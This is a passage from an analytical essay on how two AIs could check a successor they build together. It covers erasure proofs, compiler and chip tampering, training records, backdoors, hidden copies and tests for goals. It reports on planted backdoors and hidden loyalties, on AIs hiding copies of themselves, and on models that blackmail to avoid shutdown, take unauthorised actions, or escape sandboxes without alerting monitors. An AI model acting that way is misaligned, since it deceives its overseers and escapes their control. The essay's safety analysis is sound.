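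In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) tested seven of these protocols on three cheap microcontrollers, the largest of which had 440 kilobytes of memory. All seven were feasible, although slow devices could take several seconds. The guarantees are sometimes partial. In one example, with 8 kilobytes of memory, 71 timed questions and a 1-in-1,000 chance that cheating would go undetected, the proof covers only 90 percent of the memory. The protocols also aren't designed to defeat forensic techniques that might recover erased data.

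A successor could run such a test on each computer it took over. Sending enough random data to a large data centre might be slow. Filling an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of storage over a connection that carries a trillion bits a second would take about three months. Some protocols instead send a short seed from which the device computes the data itself. But all of these tests cover only the machines that the successor knows about.

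### Hunting for hidden copies

In the 2019 discussion of how easily AIs might coordinate, a commenter argued that hidden copies could make cooperation harder for AIs than for people. A person who breaks an agreement has a body and can't easily hide from the government, while a program might copy itself anywhere in the world.

*AI 2027* accepts that either side could hide data centres from the other, but argues that once the successor runs most of a side's infrastructure, it will use that infrastructure to search for them. This is a stronger safeguard than outside inspection, because the successor would take over B's purchase records, power stations and chip plants. A missing shipment of chips or an unexplained drain on the power grid could reveal a data centre that A's inspectors would have missed.

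This reply is most convincing for copies that are running. A copy needs computers and electricity to run, and more of both to become a threat. If B has hidden 5 units of resources and the successor has 200, and both grow at the same rate, the successor will always have 40 times as much. To catch up, B would have to grow faster than the rest of the economy without anyone noticing. The reply is weaker for a copy stored on a disk in a disused mine, which uses no power and might escape any search. Such a copy is harmless until somebody starts it, but it could stay there until the successor makes a serious mistake or an ally offers it computers.

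The parties could also program the successor to penalise hiding resources. This could deter B even though B will have shut down by then, because B cares beforehand how far the successor will serve its goals. Suppose B would gain 5 units of value from a hidden reserve if the successor never found it, and lose 20 if the successor did. B then gains on average by hiding the reserve only if the chance of discovery is below 20 percent. But the penalty would also give A a reason to frame B by building a small data centre that looks like B's and letting the successor find it.

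A party might also hide a copy of itself without planning to attack. If A fears that the successor has an undetected flaw, a hidden copy may be its only insurance, and B may want the same protection. Each would have trouble telling whether the other's copy was insurance or preparation for an attack. The less they trusted their checks on the successor, the more reason both would have to hide a copy.

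## Checking that the agreed design is what gets built

A and B can safely hand over their resources only if they know what will receive them. Dai's argument for merging depends on the assumption that verifying a machine they build together is easier than verifying an AI that already exists. Dai offered this as an impression ("seems much easier") and didn't try to prove it. How far it holds depends on what kind of successor A and B build.

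### Why a new agent might be easier to check

An existing AI may be able to show that it is running a certain program, but showing that it is running nothing else is much harder. A participant in *How could AIs see each other's source code?* suggested a partial remedy. If B's hardware can do 100 units of computation a second and the agreed program needs 70, A can make B use the other 30 on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. This works only if A knows B's true capacity, which B has an incentive to understate. If A and B build a new machine together, they can work out its capacity by counting the chips as they install them.

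The AIs can also choose a design that is easy to check, which avoids a limit Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s. He showed that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, sketch how the argument applies to AI. Suppose a program V could correctly judge whether any program will honour the merger agreement. B could then write a program that runs V on its own code and does the opposite of whatever V predicts. V would be wrong about that program, so V can't exist.

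But A and B don't need a method that works for every program, because they can reject any design they can't check. Melo and colleagues recommend starting with a few components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. One of their examples is a filter that tests each output against a rule and replaces it with a harmless default if it fails. With such a filter, A and B could prove that the successor will never approve a map with less than the agreed share of forest, even if they don't understand how it plans.

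Writing the test is the hard part. A program can easily measure the forest on a map, but predicting whether a plan will leave a healthy forest in fifty years may be as hard as making the plan. Trying every possible input isn't practical either, since an input of only 300 bits has about 10^90 possible values.

A proof about the successor might also stop applying once the successor changes itself. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that a verifier can check one fixed system at one moment, but shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the system's next modification. A and B could avoid this problem by building a successor that accepts only changes it can prove will preserve its goals, but it would then have to reject some useful improvements. Gumbau Mezquita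 considers this kind of trade-off between generality and certainty unavoidable.

The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a more ambitious design, in which neural networks learn new knowledge and algorithms, and programmers or AIs then extract these into formally verified software. The speaker notes that people can turn only a modest fraction of what they know into code. If the same is true of AIs, a successor built this way might lack many of its builders' skills. If A and B instead train a neural network as the successor, its weights may be as hard to read as their own. The main advantage of a new machine would then be that both parties saw how it was made.

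### From the design to the running machine

Even a perfectly checkable design can go wrong on its way to becoming a machine.

| Stage | What a dishonest party could alter | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the design into source code | Add a rare condition under which the program serves only B | Both parties read the code and check proofs about it |
| Turning source code into machine code | Use a compiler that inserts hidden instructions | Independent compilers and matching builds |
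| Training, if the successor is a neural network | Change the data, their order or the starting weights | Training records and repeated training |
| Making the chips | Add circuits or change built-in instructions | Random inspection |
| Starting the machine | Load a different program after the inspection | Signed reports from the hardware, and joint guarding |

Small risks at each stage add up. If each of the five stages has an independent 1 percent chance of undetected tampering that would make the successor ignore A's goals, the total risk is about 4.9 percent. In the war example with losses of $1 trillion a side, the stronger party should merge only if the total risk is below about 1.1 percent, so the risk at each stage would have to be below about 0.2 percent.

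### A compiler that betrays clean code

A compiler translates source code, which programmers can read, into the machine code that a computer runs. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how a compiler could add behaviour to a program that doesn't appear in the program's source code. He described a compiler that recognises the Unix login program and adds a secret password to it. Anyone reading the compiler's own source code would notice this trick, so Thompson made the compiler also recognise its own source code and insert both tricks whenever it compiles a new version of itself. He could then delete both from the source code, and each new version compiled with the previous one would still contain them.

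If B supplied such a compiler, the compiler could recognise the part of the successor that weighs the two sides' goals and change the weights. A could read all the source code for both the successor and the compiler and find nothing wrong.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for this. Suppose B's compiler, K, is supposed to be the result of compiling its own source code with itself. A runs the test in three steps:

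1. A compiles K's source code with a different compiler, T, to produce K1. The machine code of K and K1 will differ because different compilers produced them, but if K is honest, they should translate any program in the same way.
2. A uses K1 to compile K's source code again, producing K2.
3. A compares K2 with K. If K is honest, they should match bit for bit. If K contains Thompson's trick and T doesn't, they will differ.

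Wheeler formally proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers. These included the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted compiler, which failed the test as it should. T can be slow or flawed, as long as its flaws don't affect the result. To fool the test, B would have to plant the same trick in T, and A can make this harder by writing T in secret.

This test suits joint construction because A and B can each use their own compiler to test the other's, without a third party. The test shows only that a compiler matches its source code, so both still have to read that code for malicious instructions.

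Once they have a compiler they trust, A and B can each compile the successor on their own machines and compare the results. This requires reproducible builds, in which the same source code and tools always produce identical files. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025) reports that 95.2 percent of the packages in one version of the Debian operating system were reproducible in November 2023, and 75.8 percent of those in Arch Linux. Failures often have mundane causes, such as a program that records when it was compiled.

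Matching files prove little if both parties used the same corrupted compiler, so they need Wheeler's test first. Drexel and colleagues also describe "bootstrappable" builds, which start from a piece of code small enough for people to read and build every later tool from it. A and B could do the same to avoid relying on any compiler either already owns.

### Checking chips by random sampling

Thompson warned that such tricks get harder to detect at lower levels, and that a well-placed one in a processor's built-in instructions would be almost impossible to find. Wheeler considered extending the compiler test to chips, but this would require design details that outsiders often can't get and a way to establish that two chips are identical, which is difficult.

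A and B could instead take apart a random sample of chips and compare them with the agreed design. Suppose B delivers 100 chips, 10 of them altered, and A picks 20 to inspect. The chance that A misses all 10 is (80/100) × (79/99) × … × (71/91), or about 9.5 percent, so A finds at least one about 90 percent of the time.

| Altered chips out of 100 | Chance of finding one by inspecting 20 | Chance of finding one by inspecting 50 |
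|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 68% | 97% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |

For large deliveries, the sample size needed depends mainly on the proportion of altered chips. If a tenth of 100,000 chips are altered, inspecting 22 gives a 90 percent chance of finding one. If only one in a thousand is altered, A has to inspect about 2,300 for the same chance. Sampling can therefore reveal widespread tampering but will probably miss a single sabotaged chip, so the parties would want a design in which no single chip matters much. For instance, the successor could run each important calculation on several randomly chosen chips and compare the answers.

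These figures assume that A always recognises an altered chip. If A recognises only half of the altered chips it inspects, its chance of catching B in the main example drops from 90 to about 66 percent. B also mustn't know, before it delivers the chips, which ones A will inspect. Inspection may destroy a chip, so A can't confirm that the chips it installs are sound, only that B took a large risk of being caught if many of them aren't.

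### Getting the hardware to report what it runs

Even if A and B have approved both the program and the chips, B might load different software when they start the machine. A comment in *Proof of Collusion* suggests combining defences against this, including audits of chip factories and chips that start only approved software.

With hardware attestation, a chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Attestation can also help when builds aren't reproducible. *Kettle* (2026), a proposal for "attested builds", notes that a bit-for-bit comparison fails if even one component compiles differently each time. Signed evidence of how a build took place can replace the comparison.

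Attestation is only as trustworthy as whoever made the chip. If B's factory installed the secret key, B could have kept a copy and used it to sign false reports. A and B could each add a signing chip of their own and accept a report only if both chips sign it. Each chip would then need a reliable way to observe what the main processor is doing.

In 2025, James Petrie and colleagues proposed a more elaborate system, "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". An extra processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure would monitor an AI chip and check that it followed agreed rules. The parties could inspect the design and later update the rules. For a joint successor, they would need to be careful about who could make updates after the handover, since whoever held that power could take control.

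### What a training record can prove

If the successor is a neural network, A and B have to check more than its source code, because most of its behaviour comes from training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents ways for a trainer to convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular model. The trainer hands over a transcript containing the data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

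The verifier can choose a few stretches of training, repeat them and compare each result with the next checkpoint. Another test takes less computation and uses the fact that a model does unusually well on data it has just seen. In GPT-2 and in models with 70 million and 1 billion parameters, this effect was strongest at the checkpoint right after the data and then faded. If B invented a checkpoint or skipped much of the declared data, the checkpoints would not show the expected pattern. The trainer must also fix the random starting weights and the order of the data in advance. Otherwise, it could start from weights close to the ones it wanted and make up a training history that leads to them.

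Choi and colleagues say that their methods aren't provably secure and will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points. The arithmetic is the same as for chips. If A repeats 50 of a run's 1,000 stretches and 100 were altered, it will almost certainly repeat at least one altered stretch. If only one was altered, A has just a 5 percent chance of repeating it.

Two parties building one successor could afford to check it by repeating the whole training run. Choi and colleagues reject this for governments, which would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers they audited, but for A and B it would only double the cost of one project. Small differences in how hardware performs calculations would still give the two runs slightly different weights, and B might hide a change within the difference A was willing to tolerate. Hatta (2026) proposes requiring AI systems to be reproducible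 bit for bit, like ordinary software, so A would not have to tolerate any difference.

Cryptographers have tried to replace such checks with mathematical proofs. In a zero-knowledge proof, the trainer shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call proving the full training of a large language model "prohibitively expensive" and cite an earlier system, Kaizen, which needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition network. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove. The method in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) requires less computation because it covers only further training that adjusts a small set of added weights.

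In Liang and colleagues' method, the trainer commits to a fixed set of weights before the auditor chooses test texts, which prevents the trainer from adjusting the model to suit the test. The trainer then proves what score those weights achieve on the texts, and doesn't have to prove how they were trained.

| Method | What it supports | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript checks (Choi and colleagues) | Most of the declared data went into the model | As little as 1.3% extra computing |
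| Proof of full training (Kaizen) | The trainer carried out every step correctly | About 15 minutes a step |
| Proof of limited further training (*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*) | The trainer correctly adjusted a small set of weights | 17 to 31 seconds a step |
| Proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | A fixed model achieves a certain score | 131 seconds for the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model |

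The 13-billion-parameter model is the largest in this group, while the most capable systems have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. The proof for that model also doesn't show how it was trained, which A and B would most want to know. These proofs take a lot of computation because the trainer has to encode and prove every operation they cover, but they let the verifier check the result without seeing the weights or repeating the work. A and B have less need for this because they are building the successor together, so they might do better to watch the training and repeat it. Even a perfect record of how they made the successor would not show what goals it had learned.

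### What rival states could check now

Proposed AI treaties give some idea of what distrustful parties could verify with existing methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing power used to train AI.

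According to MIRI's *Summary*, trainers would have to report the code, data and expected amount of computing for any training run above 10^22 operations, and the draft would ban runs above 10^24. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve each permitted run. A joint technical body could ask for checkpoints and pause the run if they looked alarming. Its staff could examine the data inside the secure facility, so trainers wouldn't have to send out copies. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site.

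Scher and colleagues believe these measures would be technically sufficient if states adopted them now, largely because advanced training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. This suggests that rivals could jointly supervise the site where a successor is built. But the treaty mainly requires inspectors to establish how much training takes place, and an error of a few percent would rarely matter. A and B have to establish exactly which program is produced, because a single hidden change could make one of them lose everything.

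Under the plan for adopting the treaty, the two countries would test verification methods together before settling on binding limits. A and B could similarly build a small, harmless machine first, take turns trying to sabotage it and see how often the other noticed. But each would have a reason to save its best methods of sabotage for the real successor, so a high detection rate would be only mildly reassuring.

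### Who builds the instruments, and who can understand the results

Whichever side supplies the instruments at the building site, the other has to worry that they might interfere with the successor or give false readings. One solution is for B to bring ten identical instruments and let A choose one at random to use and take the other nine apart. Provided A can recognise tampering, it will find it 90 percent of the time if B has tampered with one instrument, and every time if B has tampered with two or more.

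Checking that the agreed design is what gets built is hard when one party is much more capable than the other. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that even a blind spot in one area might let one AI hide its intentions from another that is generally its equal. If AI B understands chip design far better than AI A, A could inspect a sabotaged circuit and approve it.

Mathematical proofs reduce this disadvantage because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that people can validate a safety proof whether or not the AI that wrote it is aligned. With the method in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours at the faster rate, while a laptop can check the combined proof in 0.13 seconds. If A is weaker than B, it could therefore ask B to write the proof and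 check it with a small program that A wrote itself.

A proof covers only the statement it proves. B could propose a statement that seems to capture the agreement but has a loophole A can't see, or build a chip that behaves as specified but also leaks information by radio. A would be safer if it wrote the statement itself and insisted on a design simple enough to understand, though a simpler successor might achieve less for both.

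A could also accept more risk in return for a larger share. In the land example, a party that expects 0.5 without a merger needs at least 25 percent of the land from an honest successor. If it sees a 10 percent chance that undetected tampering will leave it with nothing, it needs about 31 percent.

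## Checking the goals of a successor made by training

A and B could repeat every step of a successor's training, get identical weights, and still be wrong about what the successor will do once it owns their resources. In ordinary software, anyone who can read the code can find the rules a programmer wrote. In training, a neural network produces outputs, the trainer scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody writes the goals in directly, and many different goals can earn the same scores.

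Suppose A and B score the successor on thousands of maps, rewarding plans that put half the land under forest, and the forest on every map happens to be natural woodland. The successor might come to favour woodland, any dense green cover, or approval from whoever scores the maps. Any of these goals would earn full marks in training. They would lead to different behaviour only later, when the successor could cover A's half with the cheapest green crop, or when nobody was left to score it.

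In *AI 2027*, a fictional company trains its model to follow a written specification but can't check whether the training worked. The company can say only that the model seems to be following the specification so far. Its researchers wonder whether the model is committed to honesty or has learned to be honest only about things that evaluators can check.

The successor's goals could be wrong because of an honest mistake, such as the green crop, or because B planted a hidden loyalty that makes the successor serve B in circumstances that A never tests. Both parties want to find honest mistakes, so they can pool their methods. But if B has planted a loyalty, it will try to defeat A's search, and it knows many of A's tests because the two agreed on them. B may also keep quiet about an honest mistake that favours solar panels.

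### What theory says about planted loyalties

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger known to whoever planted it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could later sell applicants a tiny change to their forms that guarantees approval. In a merger, B will have shut down before it can use a backdoor, so a hidden copy of B or an ally would have to supply the trigger.

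Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The proof relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. An inspector who can query the original and altered models, but can't read their code, can't feasibly find even one input on which they differ. This kind of backdoor can also survive further training.

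Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. In this case, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even if the inspector has the weights, the data and the random numbers. The proof assumes, as cryptographers also do, that certain mathematical problems have no fast solution. They leave open whether the same can be done with other popular training methods, so the result doesn't show that a trainer could hide a backdoor this well in a large language model.

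For A and B, this exposes a gap in training records. If B alone chose the random starting weights, they could already contain the backdoor, even if the trainer fixed them in advance. A could then repeat the whole run and reproduce the backdoor. The parties can close this gap by generating the random numbers together, as they would for a shared die roll. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest similar remedies, but warn that these work only when the untrusted side supplies nothing but computing power. B would also supply expertise, including ideas about the design and the data.

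A later result makes the data look less dangerous. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied backdoors that a trainer plants only through the labels on training examples (the answers the model learns to give). If a model can learn to recognise a trigger from such examples, an inspector with the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn to recognise it the same way. If the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, training can't plant the backdoor either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted recovery.

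The result doesn't cover tampered randomness, direct changes to the weights, or training inputs the attacker has designed to carry hidden information. A would also need examples of the trigger, which B would make as rare as possible. Still, generating the randomness jointly and repeating the training would push B towards attacking through the data, where the theory is more favourable to A.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

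*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove backdoors nobody has detected, and compares them to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. One example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then has it add the two results. The random number cancels out. All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time, so if the user repeats this with fresh random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly correct. An attacker who corrupted the answer for one particular *x* and *y* gains nothing, because the user never enters that pair directly.

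This trick needs a known relationship between the answers to different questions. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their methods work when the true answers nearly follow certain simple patterns, such as linear or polynomial functions. The best use of a continent under a merger agreement probably follows no such pattern. Some parts of the successor do, such as a formula weighing acres of forest against acres of panels, but A and B could write those parts as ordinary code instead of training them.

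A backdoor is easier to remove once someone has found its trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a method that identifies the trigger and then retrains the model on 512 ordinary prompts. Across twelve combinations of attack and model, the attacks' average success rate fell from 95 to 1 percent, and the models' ordinary performance hardly changed. These were known types of attack on models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, but B could prepare a new type for the successor.

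### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A might try to rule out hidden loyalties by reading all the training data, but experiments in 2025 showed that data can influence a model in ways a reader can't see. Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, the networks that developers train further to make finished models.

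*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists of numbers for each trait. Before training, the student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. After training on the numbers from a wolf-loving teacher built on the same model, it mentioned wolves in up to 50.4 percent.

They also found the effect fragile. It appeared when they trained a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. Another model they tested, Llama 3.1, didn't show it at all. They couldn't examine how OpenAI trains its models, in which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably.

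Fragility is only partly reassuring to an inspector. Nief and colleagues trained a student with opening instructions that called it ChatGPT. Under those same instructions, the student mentioned wolves up to 97.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent under Qwen's usual instructions. An inspector who tried only the usual instructions would have missed the student's tendency to mention wolves.

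The danger would be greatest if A and B started from a copy of B to save time, then used LoRA to train it on data that B had produced. Because the successor would have the same base as its teacher, even harmless-looking data could strengthen B's preferences. A and B might be tempted to use LoRA because cryptographic proofs of training take much less computation with it. Training a new network from random weights would avoid both the shared base and LoRA, but A and B would then have to teach it everything they know.

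### An audit with a known answer

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested in 2025 whether auditors could uncover a model's hidden objective. They trained a language model to seek high ratings from the automated systems that score models during training, even by exploiting those systems' errors, and to conceal this. Four teams then looked for anything wrong with the model without knowing what the objective was. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

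This is the most encouraging result for A and B, who would have at least as much access as the successful teams. But four teams and one model are a very small sample, and the teams knew they were in an audit exercise. They could also search the training data for descriptions of the errors that the model exploited, whereas B would try to leave no such descriptions.

### How well developers can instil goals

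There is more evidence about honest mistakes, because AI companies constantly try to give models particular values. Anthropic has a long document, which it calls a constitution, that describes how its Claude models should behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of training models to follow it, and measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three fictional situations, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

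| Further training | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of behaving well in similar situations | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the values behind the choice | About 3% |
| A larger set of the examples with explanations | About 1% |
| Conversations advising users about their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice conversations achieved this with 1/28 as much text as the larger set of examples. They also improved the model's behaviour in broader audits, whereas training on situations like the test did little to improve behaviour outside it. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

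The results depended heavily on how the researchers prepared the data. Claude drafted the advice conversations and then rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. The misbehaviour rate was about 1 percent with the rewriting and 19 percent without it. If A and B produced training data in a similar way, they would have to check every step, because whoever did the rewriting could strongly influence the outcome.

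Earlier training also affects a model's values. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models received identical final training but adopted different values because they had first learned from documents about different specifications. This suggests a written agreement between A and B could shape a successor's values. It also means A can't judge those values from the last stage of training alone.

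AIs may be better than people at fixing failures they can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced every problem, also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, and beat methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

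Some honest mistakes in a successor would be easy to measure. In the land example, the parties could ask the successor to divide a map. If it was meant to weigh both goals equally but gave A's goals a weight of 55 percent, it would put about 60 percent of the land under forest, and B would notice. A misunderstanding of what counts as forest on a planet with different plants would be harder to spot.

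Anthropic's own researchers don't think they have solved this problem. In Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team that studies the inside of Claude models says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues show that some methods generalise much better than others, but also say their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. These limits matter for a successor because it would spend its whole existence in a situation that no earlier AI had been in.

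### When the successor suspects a test

A test reveals less about a model's goals if the model can recognise that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

A model can consider this possibility without acting on it, so Anthropic also looked for signs of its influence in the model's internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave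 better or worse.

A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that the effect can be large. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs on a task designed to tempt models into cheating. When peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 percent). peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

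Models also sometimes treat real situations as tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to break into a simulated network but also had internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

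Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training could explain it, or the newer models could have suspected they were being tested. A and B would face the same uncertainty about a successor that passed all their tests.

Suppose A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the successor has the wrong goals, and needs to reduce that chance to the 1.1 percent that the stronger party could accept in the war example. Suppose also that a successor with the wrong goals behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise reveals those goals.

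| Share of tests a bad successor would recognise | Clean results A needs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 22 |
| 99% | About 230 |
| 100% | No number is enough |

These figures also assume that recognising one test doesn't help the successor recognise the next. It might learn what A's tests have in common, and A would then need many more tests. The real handover is also hard to imitate, since A would have to make a test copy believe that it controlled every factory and that both parties had shut down.

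Reading the successor's reasoning may not reveal its goals. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. AISI also tested models in simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a model can do. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

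AISI had warned of this trend in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), for which its researchers interviewed 25 experts about how AI systems might become harder to audit and monitor. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

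### From a specification to a treaty

*AI 2027* argues that whoever can align a superintelligence to a specification can also align it to a treaty. This is plausible as a claim about training. Both are texts, and neither the methods of Kutasov and colleagues nor those of Li and colleagues require a single party to have written the text. A treaty might be harder to follow if A and B left some clauses vague because they couldn't agree, but they could train the successor on worked examples of how to read those clauses.

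The claim depends on people first learning to align a superintelligence to a specification, which they can't yet do reliably. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub considers most current models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. Anthropic also found the blackmail problem in its Claude 4 models and could change the training of later ones, but A and B would not have that chance.

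Even a perfect training method wouldn't be enough for A and B to trust the successor. A company that aligns a model to its own specification only has to convince itself that the training worked, but A also has to know that B didn't use the same method to align the successor to B. Better ways of instilling goals would make it easier to build an honest successor, but also easier to plant a hidden loyalty. A and B therefore need better auditing too, and it could improve more slowly than training.

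### Whether A and B have better odds than today's auditors

A and B would have several advantages over today's auditors. They would have the weights and all the data, and access to these separated the teams that succeeded in the 2025 audit from the one that failed. They could also generate the random numbers together, refuse to use either party's network as the base, and choose a design that is easier to inspect. They could train many copies, examine some in ways that destroy them, and look inside the network for signs that the successor suspects it is being tested. If they are much better researchers than people, they may find methods nobody has thought of.

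AI companies already have most of this access to their own models, but they still aren't certain of the models' goals. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about, but lists as a limitation that awareness of testing may be more common than it believes. It also rates the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment as low. A couldn't assume that the risk from B was low, because B would help design the successor and could gain control of the whole world by corrupting it.

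The parties' skill at designing tests may not help much, because they would probably want a successor at least as capable as themselves, and it would be at least as good at recognising tests as they were at designing them. They could start with a less capable successor that they understood better, but it would have to improve itself after the handover, when neither party would be there to check its goals again.

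## Escrow and merger closings in human deals

People who don't trust each other enough to exchange things directly can use escrow, in which a third party, the escrow agent, holds money or documents until both sides have met agreed conditions. The escrow agent doesn't have to share either side's goals or have much skill, so buyers and sellers avoid most of the testing that A and B would have to do on a successor. But they rely on courts and regulators that A and B don't have.

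### How an escrow works

The California Department of Real Estate's *Escrow*, a guide to property sales in that state, calls an escrow "a small and short-lived trust arrangement". The sale of a house goes roughly like this:

1. The buyer and seller sign a contract and give the agent written instructions. These cover the price, the inspections, the closing date and who pays each fee.
2. The seller deposits a signed deed, and the buyer deposits money. A bank that is lending to the buyer sends its own instructions and funds.
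3. The agent checks that everything the instructions require has arrived. It also waits for the payments to clear, which can take up to ten days.
4. The agent sends the deed for public recording, pays the seller and delivers the documents to the buyer.
5. If one side has not performed by the deadline, the two can agree to cancel, and each takes back what it deposited.

The escrow agent has no discretion and acts only on written instructions, which neither side can change alone once both have signed. It can't even decide that the buyer has failed to perform. If the two sides disagree, the agent can ask a court to settle the dispute, a procedure called interpleader.

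Lawyers who act as escrow agents have similar duties. Under North Carolina State Bar rules, they must be impartial and may not argue for either side in a dispute over the money. A New York State judge restated the rule that an escrow agent owes both sides the duty of a trustee and may release a deposit only on "strict compliance" with the agreement.

The escrow agent normally earns a fee for handling the deal and gets no more if one side wins a dispute. California also has rules against conflicts of interest. For example, a developer selling new houses can't make buyers use an escrow company in which the developer owns 5 percent or more.

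### From signing to the last payment in a company sale

The sale of a company usually has two stages. The two sides commit to the deal at signing, and the buyer pays and takes control at closing, often weeks or months later. Regulators may have to approve the sale in between.

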